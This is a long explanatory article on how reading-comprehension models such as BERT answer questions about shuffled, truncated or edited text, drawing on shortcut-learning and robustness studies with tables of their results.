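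A likely explanation is that Sugawara and colleagues shuffled blocks as long as the answer, not single words. If the answer has three words, the shuffled passage has an abrupt break after every third word. A model trained on thousands of such passages could learn to find the breaks and use them to work out how long the answer is and where it can start and end, which the intact passage doesn't reveal.

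The SQuAD 2.0 results support the same conclusion. After training on passages with all their words shuffled, BERT correctly abstained on 97.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 79.9% for the ordinary model on intact passages. The retrained model also had an F1 of 63.6 on the answerable questions, close to the 68.0 of the SQuAD 1.1 model, which never abstains, so it wasn't abstaining on everything. It seems to have distinguished the two kinds of question better in scrambled text than the ordinary model did in readable text. An unanswerable question has no reference answer to set the block length, so the experimenters must have cut those passages by some other rule, and the model may have learned to recognize the difference.

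If so, the retrained scores for the two word shuffles on extractive tests are inflated, including the 82.4 on SQuAD 1.1. The multiple-choice tests don't have this problem. On MCTest, retraining recovered only about a quarter of the loss from the within-sentence shuffle, compared with about 70% on SQuAD 1.1. Deleting function words doesn't involve blocks either, so the 85.4 is more reliable.

### Information that a model can use

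Information theory offers a more exact way to state what retraining measures. Its standard quantity, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for a predictor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the drawback of this assumption with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't break it.

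Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the predictors to a chosen set V, such as all networks of a given design. Let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the true outcome y after seeing x. Then H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor in V can achieve, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average without access to x. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

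I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it depends on how the data encode Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) considers a V with only linear predictors. Data that encode Y in a strongly nonlinear way may then have high mutual information with Y but very little usable information. Processing can also increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. Restoring word order would do the same for a network that can't unscramble sentences.

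O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, applied this measure to language models, which predict the next word of a text from the words before it. They wanted to know which features of the more distant text help. Their measure needs three models, each trained on the kind of text it is tested on. One sees the distant text intact, one sees it corrupted and one sees only the nearby text. If L is a model's loss, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct next word, then

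ablated information = (L_corrupted − L_intact) / (L_nearby − L_intact).

The denominator is the benefit of having the distant text, and the numerator is the part of that benefit the corruption removes. A value of 0 means the corruption removes nothing usable, and 1 means the corrupted text is no better than having no distant text.

Suppose the loss is 3.04 with only nearby text, 3.00 with the distant text intact and 3.01 with its sentences shuffled. The ablated information is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. Now suppose a model trained only on ordinary text has a loss of 3.05 on the shuffled version. The formula then gives 125%, which is more information than the distant text provided. A model trained on shuffled text could learn to ignore the distant part and get 3.04, so at least 0.01 of the loss must come from the unfamiliar input.

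These invented losses are similar in scale to real ones. Researchers often report language-model results as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. In this example, adding the distant text lowers perplexity from 20.9 to 20.1, or about 4%. O'Connor and Andreas found a similar gain when they lengthened the context from 256 to 768 tokens, so their percentages are shares of a small improvement.

### What distant text contributes

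O'Connor and Andreas trained each model from scratch on 103 million words of Wikipedia, using the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In every sequence, they corrupted the first 512 tokens and left the rest intact. The mid-range results cover the 256 tokens right after the corrupted stretch. The long-range results cover the next 256, where the model has at least 256 intact tokens of context.

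| Change to the distant text | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Groups of three shuffled within sentences | 16% | 35% |
| Groups of three shuffled throughout | 31% | 50% |
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Replaced by earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

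Sentence order contributes little at either distance. Word order contributes more, and surprisingly its share is larger in the long range. O'Connor and Andreas describe the losses from shuffling words within groups of three as relatively small, and note that such a shuffle can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". "Relatively small" fits the mid-range figures better than the long-range ones, where the same shuffle removes two-fifths of the usable information and shuffling all the words within each sentence removes 55%.

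In the last row, replacing the distant text with an earlier part of the same article removes more than half the benefit. This suggests that distant text does more than indicate the topic, since the earlier part should do that almost as well.

Deleting words did less damage than shuffling them. In the mid-range, keeping only nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. In the long range, keeping only content words made predictions slightly better than keeping everything. Deletion can't add information, so this improvement reflects a limit of the training. The models' perplexity was about 11% worse on new text than on their training text, and O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shortened context gave the models less to memorize. Unlike Sugawara and colleagues, they left no placeholders for deleted words, so the positions of those words could not have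 helped the models. They also counted numbers as function words.

They then tested several of the same corruptions on a model trained only on intact text. Shuffling sentences still did little harm, and so did shuffling within small groups of words in the mid-range. But deleting words now hurt the predictions badly, including deletions that had removed almost no usable information when the models trained on them. The first experiment shows that a model can learn to do without function words in distant text, so the second experiment alone would make those words seem more important than they are.

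O'Connor and Andreas warn that the same analysis might lead to very different conclusions for question answering. A language model's loss is averaged over every word, and most words in an article don't depend on who outbid whom 300 words earlier. But the answer to a reading comprehension question can depend on that detail. A shuffle that removes 14% of the average benefit could therefore remove all the information needed to answer some questions while leaving others unaffected.

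### Sentence order in newer models

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) studied the effect of distance more closely, using the larger models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and ten collections of writing and speech in seven languages. Barenholtz took a stretch of 30 tokens from each document and gave the model increasing amounts of the preceding text, up to 1,024 tokens. He measured how much the perplexity of the stretch fell, then subtracted the fall when the same preceding tokens were in random order. The remainder per added token, which is the benefit of order at distance d, declined roughly as 1/d. At that rate, the order of the text from 10 to 100 tokens back contributes about as much in total as the order of the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens back, which contains ten times as many tokens.

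For eight of the collections, Barenholtz also compared intact text with text whose sentences he had shuffled or put in reverse order. The benefit of correct sentence order shrank with distance and had almost disappeared by about 100 tokens back. Beyond that, nearly all the remaining benefit came from keeping each sentence intact.

This fits the long-range results of O'Connor and Andreas, where shuffling sentences removed 14% of the usable information and shuffling all words removed 84%. It extends those results to other languages and to models trained on far more text. It also suggests that, at least for predicting words, a model needs distant sentences to be readable more than it needs them in order, which may be one reason sentence shuffling does so little harm on reading tests.

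But Barenholtz did not retrain the models, so part of the apparent benefit of word order may reflect Llama doing worse on gibberish, which was rare in its training data. His main control doesn't rule this out. He ran the same procedure on sequences of random tokens and found almost no benefit of order, but such sequences are equally unlike the training data before and after shuffling. This is less of a problem when comparing intact with sentence-shuffled text, since every sentence remains ordinary English or Finnish.

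### Pretraining on shuffled text

All the retrained reading models had been pretrained on ordinary text, so they had learned how English works before training on the scrambled passages. Sinha and colleagues prevented this by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia, with the words of every sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. They then fine-tuned and tested it on ordinary text.

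On the tasks scored by accuracy, this model was on average only 3.3 points worse than one pretrained normally. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of tests on single sentences and sentence pairs. Two control models did much worse. One was pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so words from the same sentence no longer appeared together. The other was pretrained on normal text but had no position embeddings, the vectors that encode each word's position, so it could not use word order.

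| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 82.6 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary text, no position embeddings | 63.4 | 77.6 | 57.2 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together, and that fine-tuning can then teach it whatever a task requires about word order. Their PAWS results support the second point. The model they pretrained on shuffled text reached 89.7% accuracy on ordinary PAWS sentences when fine-tuned on ordinary examples but 73.3% when fine-tuned on shuffled ones, so it must have learned about word order from the ordinary examples.

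Before fine-tuning, the model trained on shuffled text was clearly worse at grammar than the ordinary model. One test required choosing between the singular and plural forms of a verb, with another noun between the verb and its subject. The ordinary model chose the right form 91.2% of the time and the model trained on shuffled text 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models retained some information about word order. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence, using the vectors a model computes for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the ordinary model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings.

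They trace this to how Sinha and colleagues shuffled the text. The words were shuffled first, and RoBERTa then split the rarer ones into pieces. If "outbid" becomes "out" and "bid", the two pieces stay together and in order wherever the word lands, so the model can still learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces instead of whole words, small models learned a little about position, apparently because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

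The classifier result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model receives each word's position as part of its input and the classifier shows only that the model retains this information. A model can do that without learning that subjects usually precede verbs in English, and the verb test suggests that the shuffled model learned little about such patterns.

The reply is stronger on the choice of tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harder tests. Three of these use written passages: MultiRC; BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; and ReCoRD, in which the model fills in a name missing from a statement about a news article. Another, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to when both candidates are equally plausible unless it follows who did what.

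| Test | Ordinary pretraining | Words shuffled within sentences | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD, F1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| BoolQ, accuracy | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| MultiRC, F1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| MultiRC, exact match | 21.9 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| WinoGrande, accuracy | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Models pretrained on shuffled text show some of their largest losses on ReCoRD and WinoGrande, whose makers had filtered out questions with easy cues. On these tests, fine-tuning on ordinary text did not make up for the shuffled pretraining. Ravishankar and colleagues count MultiRC among the tests on which scores barely fall. This is true of its F1, but its exact-match score, which requires every option of a question to be judged correctly, falls by almost a third.

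Neither study included extractive tests such as SQuAD, which Sinha and colleagues left to future work. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested their shuffled models on word analogies and again found only slight differences from the ordinary model, some favouring the shuffled models. It lists several possible explanations but says none has been widely validated.

### A different route to the same answer

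A retrained model's success on shuffled passages is still evidence about the test. It is even weaker evidence about how the ordinary model reads, because training on shuffled text may have taught the retrained model a method the ordinary one never uses.

One such method is to restore the order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) finds that the preceding words without their order carry almost as much information about the next word as the ordered text does, provided a procedure first infers plausible orders. O'Connor and Andreas found large losses when they shuffled all the words, but both results can hold. Inferring an order takes extra computation, and they measured only the information that a GPT-2 network can extract by itself from 512 scrambled tokens at a time.

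If a retrained BERT answered questions by first restoring the original word order, it would be using its knowledge of grammar, so its success would be poor evidence that the questions don't require such knowledge. Sinha and colleagues doubt that their models did this. They had used a single random seed, which could have made the shuffles of equally long sentences easier to undo, but varying the seed hardly changed the results. They add that a model can infer only the most likely order, while grammar concerns the actual one. From the words "dentist", "outbid" and "teacher", a model can infer that one person outbid the other, but it can only guess which.

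A model trained on shuffled text can still be sensitive to word order. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned a normally pretrained RoBERTa on MNLI sentences whose words had been shuffled. It scored 83.0% on intact test sentences and 80.0% on shuffled ones, even though its fine-tuning data included no intact examples of the task.

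## How a model can answer without grammar or word order

A model may not need to restore the order of a scrambled passage. Simpler methods often lead to the right answer, and many of them use only clues that remain in the corrupted text.

### Matching question words and answer types

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a simple rule for extractive tests. The rule considers only phrases of the type the question asks for, such as dates or people, and selects the one with the most question words nearby.

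They illustrate it with the SQuAD question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building activity in numerous palaces and churches. A later sentence gives Krasinski Palace (1677–1683) and Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) as examples, along with St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). The rule works as follows:

1. "When" asks for a time, so the candidates are the three pairs of years.
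2. The content words to look for are "building", "activity", "occur", "St.", "Kazimierz" and "Church".
3. The last three of these stand right before 1688–1692, so that is the answer.

The answer is correct, but the rule doesn't check that the years refer to building, which a careful reader would infer from the earlier sentence.

Deleting the passage's function words leaves all these clues in place. So does shuffling its sentences, because the church and its years are in the same sentence. Shuffling the words within that sentence separates the names from the years, so the rule still identifies the sentence but no longer identifies which of its three dates is the answer. Shuffling all the words in the passage also scatters the clues to the right sentence. BERT's losses on SQuAD 1.1 fit this pattern, rising from 1.2 points for shuffled sentences to 55.6 for a full shuffle. But a model that used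 grammar could lose points in the same order, so the fit doesn't prove that BERT follows the rule.

Weissenborn and colleagues built the rule into a small neural network. It scores each candidate phrase, running from word s to word e, as

g(s, e) = g_type(s, e) + g_context(s, e).

The type score compares the phrase and its closest neighbours with the words that indicate the answer type, such as "when" or "what year". The context score measures how many of the 5, 10 and 20 words on each side also occur in the question or resemble a word in it. The network averages over these windows, so word order within them makes no difference. It skips function words when it counts identical words.

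This network had an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD 1.1. A recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence, scored 58.2. Adding a single feature that marks the passage words also found in the question raised its score by almost 14 points, to 71.8. With a few more additions, this network, called FastQA, reached 76.3, close to the best systems of the time. The first network, which can't use word order, scored 20 points lower than FastQA, so the rule alone doesn't explain scores in the high seventies.

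The researchers also inspected 50 of FastQA's correct answers and 55 of its errors by hand. The rule would have produced about 44 of the correct answers, and about 35 of the errors came from applying it where it fails. For example, one question asks which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism. The right answer is Taoism, but FastQA took its answer from a mention of Tibetan Buddhism, which is also a religion and shares a word with the question. Weissenborn and colleagues suspect that other models mostly learn the same rule. Their evidence for that is weaker, because they designed FastQA around the rule and gave it the matching words as input, and nobody did either for BERT.

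### One sentence is often enough

The rule works well on SQuAD partly because most answers depend on a single sentence. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined 50 SQuAD questions. They judged 49 answerable, and 92% of those required only one sentence. The sample is small, but the result is close to Lai and colleagues' estimate.

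Min and colleagues then trained and tested a model on just the sentence containing the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, versus 83.1 for the same model given whole passages. This shows that the rest of the passage is mostly unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a model can find the right sentence, because the researchers used the reference answer to pick it. Finding it is fairly easy on SQuAD, though. TF-IDF, a standard search measure that counts shared words and weights rare ones more heavily, ranked the right sentence first for 81.2% of the questions. On NewsQA, which has much longer passages, it did so for only 49.8%.

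The sentence that contains the answer can also contain other phrases of the right type. In one SQuAD sentence, Denver's defense sacked quarterback Cam Newton seven times and forced him into three turnovers. The model answered incorrectly when asked how many times the defense forced him into turnovers. Both numbers are of the right type, so choosing between them requires working out what each one counts.

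*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) reports that 76.3% of SQuAD 1.1 questions have their answer in the passage sentence that shares the most content words with the question. BiDAF, a widely used model from before BERT, had an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. Word overlap evidently helps BiDAF, but a model that always picked its answer from the most similar sentence would score far below 66.4 on the rest.

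In their 2019 study, Sugawara and colleagues kept only the sentence in each passage that was most similar to the question, then tested BERT on what remained. This table shows the scores, and also those from a test in which part-of-speech codes replaced the words in the passages and questions.

| Version of the input | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | DuoRC | HotpotQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
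| Intact | 91.5 | 81.9 | 77.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Most similar sentence only | 68.5 | 72.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Part-of-speech codes | 61.2 | 59.4 | 39.0 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 26.1 |

On SQuAD 1.1, this deletion removes about 70% of the average passage, often including the answer. If the answer remains for 76.3% of questions, as in the 2018 study, BERT's overall F1 of 68.5 corresponds to about 90 (68.5 / 0.763) on those questions, which is almost its score on intact passages. The estimate is rough because the two studies may not have selected exactly the same sentences. But it suggests that BERT lost points mainly because the answer was gone, and seldom because it needed the other sentences to recognize the answer.

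In HotpotQA, by contrast, the sentence most similar to the question may contain only the first of several facts needed to answer it.

High scores on such questions show that word matching would work, but they don't show that models rely on it. Better evidence comes from questions where word matching misleads. The 2018 study also tested BiDAF on a version of SQuAD with hand-written distracting sentences in the passages. BiDAF's F1 was 77.2 on ordinary SQuAD but 50.4 on this version, and 35.5 when the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. Similarly, Sen and Saffari found that when a question shared more words with its passage, more of their five BERT models answered it correctly if it had an answer, and fewer correctly abstained if it had none.

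### Matching patterns without knowing the words

For the part-of-speech test, Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word with its word class and a number. A word keeps its number throughout a passage and its question, but gets a new one in the next passage, so a model can't learn what any number means. BERT, retrained on this code, still had an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD 1.1. In the question about the Virgin Mary's appearance at Lourdes, the important parts look like this:

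| | Words | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear | preposition 4, wh-word 2, verb 6, other 0, noun 7, noun 8, adverb 4, verb 4 |
| Passage | the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous | other 0, noun 7, noun 8, adverb 3, verb 4, preposition 4, noun 27, noun 28, noun 29 |

Noun 7, noun 8, an adverb and verb 4 occur in the same order in the passage and the question. Preposition 4 comes next in the passage and also begins the question. In the passage, it is followed by nouns 27 to 29, which is the answer BERT gave.

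The method requires no knowledge of saints or apparitions, but it does depend on word order and function words. The code preserves word order and gives "to" the same number in the question and the passage. People can do this too. If told that a florp glimmed to a dax, anyone who knows English can say to whom the florp glimmed. The result therefore shows that many SQuAD questions don't require knowing what the words mean. It can't explain how BERT answers questions about shuffled text, because shuffling breaks the pattern.

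The method also needs questions and answers that reuse the passage's words. RACE's answer options seldom do, and BERT scores 26.1% on the coded version, about the same as guessing. Long passages with many similar patterns also make the method less effective. On HotpotQA, BERT's F1 on coded text was 16.8. It rose to 56.4 when the researchers removed the distracting paragraphs, compared with 76.3 on ordinary text without those paragraphs.

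### Answering from part of the input

A model that can answer without the passage may be unaffected when the passage is corrupted. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested partial-input baselines on five benchmarks. To remove the question's information, they paired each passage with a random question. To remove the passage's information, they replaced the text with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy for all tests except SQuAD. They used different models for different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

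| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences of a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the story. The sentence alone is often enough to tell which of the ten candidate verbs fits. In Who-did-What, the question is the first sentence of a news article with a name missing, and the passage is another article about the same events. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their passage-only model had memorized facts about particular people.

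A test can require both the question and the passage without requiring grammar. SQuAD has been called an unusually carefully designed test because models score so low when given only one of the two. But the rule of Weissenborn and colleagues, which compares the question's words with the passage's, also fails when either is missing.

Models can sometimes also answer without most of the question. The only date in one SQuAD passage is November 2014, when hackers targeted Sony Pictures. Asked when the hackers got into the company's e-mail system, BiDAF answered "November 2014", and it gave the same answer when the question was just "When".

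Few SQuAD questions are this easy. The questions average about 12 words. In the 2018 study by Sugawara and colleagues, BiDAF's F1 was 14.9 with only the first word of the question, 25.0 with the first two and 44.6 with the first four. In the 2019 study, BERT scored 12.0 without any question and 15.2 with only the question word. The answer type is therefore useful mainly in combination with other words from the question.

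On Natural Questions, the first word helps more. Sen and Saffari report an F1 of 50.3 with only the first word of the question, compared with 32.7 with no question and 73.5 with the whole question. On SQuAD 2.0, their model did better with no question (49.5) than with the first word (22.8). It correctly abstained more often without a question, so the 49.5 doesn't show that it could guess the questions.

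They also wrote a program that picks an answer using only the question's first word. For "who" it returns the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date, and for "where" the first location. Its F1 was 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, or 49% and 40% of their BERT models' scores. A simpler program, which returned the first person named for every question, scored 24.1 and 26.7. These scores seem too high for such crude methods, and part of them may come from unanswerable questions on which the programs found no suitable name and correctly returned nothing.

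### Cues in the answer options and positions

In multiple-choice tests, a model can do better than guessing by using only the options. When Sugawara and colleagues removed both the passage and the question from RACE, BERT still chose the right option 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nearly ten points of BERT's RACE score could therefore come from the options alone, and changing the passage might not affect those points.

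A model may also be able to choose an answer by comparing the options with the passage. In the 2018 study, an older model scored 42.7% on RACE with the full question and 36.4% with only the question's first word. Sugawara and colleagues infer that, in the questions it still solved, the wrong options appear less in the passage than the right one, or not at all. If so, a model could succeed by counting the words each option shares with the passage, and changing the word order would not affect the count.

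A model can also use the position of the answer as a cue. Ko and colleagues trained a BERT model only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage, and it had an F1 of 37.5 on the whole SQuAD test. A model trained on an equally large random sample scored 85.1, so the skewed positions caused the low score, not the smaller training set. Shuffling the sentences in the skewed training passages spread the answers out and raised the score to 81.9.

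A model that relies on position can still find the answer when function words are deleted or words are shuffled within sentences, because the answer stays in roughly the same place. Shuffling the sentences moves the answer, so reliance on position can't explain why sentence shuffling does so little harm on SQuAD. It could, however, make sentence order seem important on tests where answers naturally cluster in one part of the passage. MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, is one such test. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) found that its answers are strongly skewed towards the start of the paragraph.

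### Word matching inside the network

All this evidence comes from comparing inputs with answers, but in *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) also looked inside a RoBERTa model for the parts that match words. They used QNLI, the task of matching questions with sentences that answer them. When they shuffled the words of questions that models had classified correctly, the answers stayed correct 89.4% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. For example, RoBERTa was almost as confident that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo answered the shuffled question "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?" as it was for the original question.

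RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. An attention head assigns each word a set of weights over all the words in the input, which determine how much information that word takes from each of them. Pham and colleagues started with 1,776 examples in which the sentence answered the question and five different shuffles left the model's decision unchanged. For each head, they found the three strongest links from a question word to a word in the sentence. They then picked the head whose linked words were most alike in spelling, such as "manage" and "managed".

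In 1,453 of the examples, the chosen head linked three nearly identical pairs of words, both with the shuffled question and with the original one. All of these cases involved only 15 heads. To test whether the model depended on these heads, the researchers set the heads' attention weights to zero and tested the model again on 5,000 examples that it had originally classified correctly. Half of the sentences contained the answer, so guessing would score 50%.

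| Examples | All heads active | 15 random heads off | 15 word-matching heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,453 random examples with the answer | 100% | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| The same number with and without the answer | 100% | 98.2% | 77.9% |
| All 5,000 | 100% | 97.0% | 75.5% |

Switching off the 15 word-matching heads removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, while switching off 15 random heads had little effect. This is causal evidence that the model uses the word-matching heads to classify these examples. The attention weights alone would not have shown this, because a head can link matching words without affecting the model's decision.

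The questions were intact when the researchers switched these heads off, so the test doesn't show that the heads keep the answers right after a shuffle. It also doesn't show that the model ignores grammar, because even a model that worked out who managed what would first have to connect "Phillips" in the question with "Phillips" in the sentence, and would fail if it couldn't.

The comparison with random heads also has a weakness. The matching heads are concentrated in the early layers (the first three handle 92% of the examples), while heads chosen at random from the whole network would mostly be in later layers. Switching off early heads may do more damage regardless of their function, because all the later layers build on their output. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control.

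With the heads switched off, the model still accepted 91.1% of the sentences that contain the answer. For the combined score to be 77.9%, its accuracy on sentences without the answer must have fallen to about 65%. This is unexpected if the heads supply evidence that a sentence contains the answer, because switching them off should then mainly make the model reject sentences that do. The heads may instead help the model detect that an important question word has no match, or switching them off may make the model more likely to accept any sentence. We can't tell which from this experiment.

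### When word matching is good reading

Word matching is arguably a sensible way to read. Someone who wants to know when a church was built would scan the page for its name and then for a year. Reading every sentence closely would take longer and often give the same answer.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, accept that people often skim to save effort. In one of their examples, the passage calls Leo Strauss a political philosopher, adds that "he" was born in Germany, and later names him as the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. A careful reader can find the author's birthplace by working out who "he" is. A model could get the same answer by picking the location closest to the word "born".

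One proposed definition of human-level competence at a task has three conditions. A system must perform the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and keep doing both on new kinds of text that such a person could handle. Word matching can meet the first condition on much of SQuAD. It partly meets the second, since the name of the church is relevant. It fails the third whenever a text has a second plausible date or a distracting sentence that repeats the question's words. FastQA's errors are of this kind, because it kept matching words where a reader would have noticed that this didn't work.

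The objection holds for questions that can be answered by matching. But people can read more closely when skimming fails, and SQuAD has too few questions that require close reading to show whether a model can do the same.

Another experiment by Pham and colleagues shows that making a model more sensitive to word order barely raises its scores on such tests. They first trained RoBERTa to recognize sentences in which they had swapped two words, then fine-tuned it on QNLI. This made it more sensitive to order, as its accuracy on shuffled versions of questions it had classified correctly was 82.4%, compared with 91.1% for a model without the extra training. Yet on intact QNLI examples it averaged 92.7%, against 92.6% for the other model. The same extra training raised the average F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 80.6 to 80.8.

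## Edits that should change the answer

An unchanged answer counts against a model only if the edit changed the right answer. Some experimenters therefore change the meaning of a passage or question, usually with a few words, and check whether the model's answer changes.

The invented boat passage can illustrate the four possible outcomes. In the original, a mechanic repaired the engine but not the mast, and people bid for the boat in August.

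| Edit | Question | Right answer after the edit | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "engine" and "mast" trade places | What did the mechanic repair? | the mast (was: the engine) | the mast | Rightly changed |
| "engine" and "mast" trade places | What did the mechanic repair? | the mast (was: the engine) | the engine | Wrongly kept |
| Sentences shuffled | In which month did people bid for the boat? | August, as before | August | Rightly kept |
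| "In May a nurse outbid a plumber for the car" added | In which month did people bid for the boat? | August, as before | May | Wrongly changed |

A model is undersensitive if it keeps its answer after an edit changes the right answer. A fair test of this requires that the edited text still make sense and that the model be able to give the new right answer. For example, a model that can't abstain can't respond correctly to an unanswerable question.

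### Deleting most of the question

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, left the passage intact and deleted words from the question. They measured a word's importance by how much its removal lowers the model's confidence. If f(y | x) is the probability of the model's original answer y to the question x, the importance of word i is

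f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i).

They removed the least important word from the question, recalculated the importance of the remaining words, and repeated this for as long as the answer stayed the same. They also searched over different orders of deletion to find the shortest questions that kept the answer.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" (Feng et al., 2018) describes removing words from a question for as long as the model's answer stays the same. For DrQA, a recurrent network trained on SQuAD 1.1, this cut the average question to 2.27 words. In one passage, Nikola Tesla takes money that John Jacob Astor had invested in a lighting system and spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to "did", it gave the same answer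 with a confidence of 0.91.

Another question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gives practice locations for both the Broncos and the Panthers, so the answer depends on which team the question names. Yet the procedure removed "Broncos" first, because the word hardly affected the model's confidence.

Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. The workers scored an F1 of 80.6 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones, so most of the shortened questions no longer contained enough information to answer them.

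A SQuAD 1.1 model has to choose some phrase from the passage, so when the question is just "did", it can only guess. Its mistake is to assign 91% probability to one phrase instead of spreading it over several. The search also selects deletions that keep the model's answer the same. For many questions, some tiny fragment is enough to produce that answer, but not just any two words will do, as BiDAF's low score with only the first two words of each question shows.

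### Replacing names in the question

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, replaced words instead of deleting them, so the questions still made sense. They used BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0, which can abstain instead of guessing. One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the attack, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. It gave the same answer with 99% confidence when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

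One program replaces names in a question with others of the same type, such as one country with another, chosen from about 5,000 names per type. A replacement counts as a success only if BERT gives the same answer with a higher probability than before. With up to six rounds of replacement and 256 candidates at a time, the program succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had answered. Replacing other words with ones of the same part of speech succeeded on up to 95%.

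Some of the new questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful replacements of each type and judged that 84% of the name replacements, but only 51% of the others, made a sensible question that no longer had the original answer. The rest included nonsense such as "Who built the monks?" and questions for which the original answer was still correct. Allowing for these faulty questions, name replacement exposed a real error on about 46% of the questions (0.547 × 0.84).

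The search could try up to 7,680 versions of a question and needed only one success, so its success rate is not the rate at which BERT would ignore a randomly chosen change of name. It shows that BERT's errors are easy to find, not that they are common in normal use. But it leaves out every case where BERT kept its answer with slightly less confidence, which would be just as wrong.

RoBERTa did better than BERT, with the search succeeding against RoBERTa at a rate of 34.5%. The two models shared many weaknesses, as the search could also fool BERT on 90.7% of the questions on which it had fooled RoBERTa.

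### Negated questions and swapped nouns

Applying the same edit to every question gives a better idea of how often models ignore a change. Sen and Saffari negated every question in their five tests, turning "was" into "wasn't" or inserting "never", and changed the expected response to "no answer". The last column below shows how well the models' answers to the negated questions matched the original answers.

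| Model trained and tested on | F1, original questions | F1, negated questions | Match with original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 40.0 | 68.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 55.5 | 42.0 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 70.7 | 16.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 97.9 | 2.0 |

The models trained on Natural Questions and NewsQA mostly ignored the negation. The SQuAD 2.0 model handled it almost perfectly but may not have understood it. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it sees either word.

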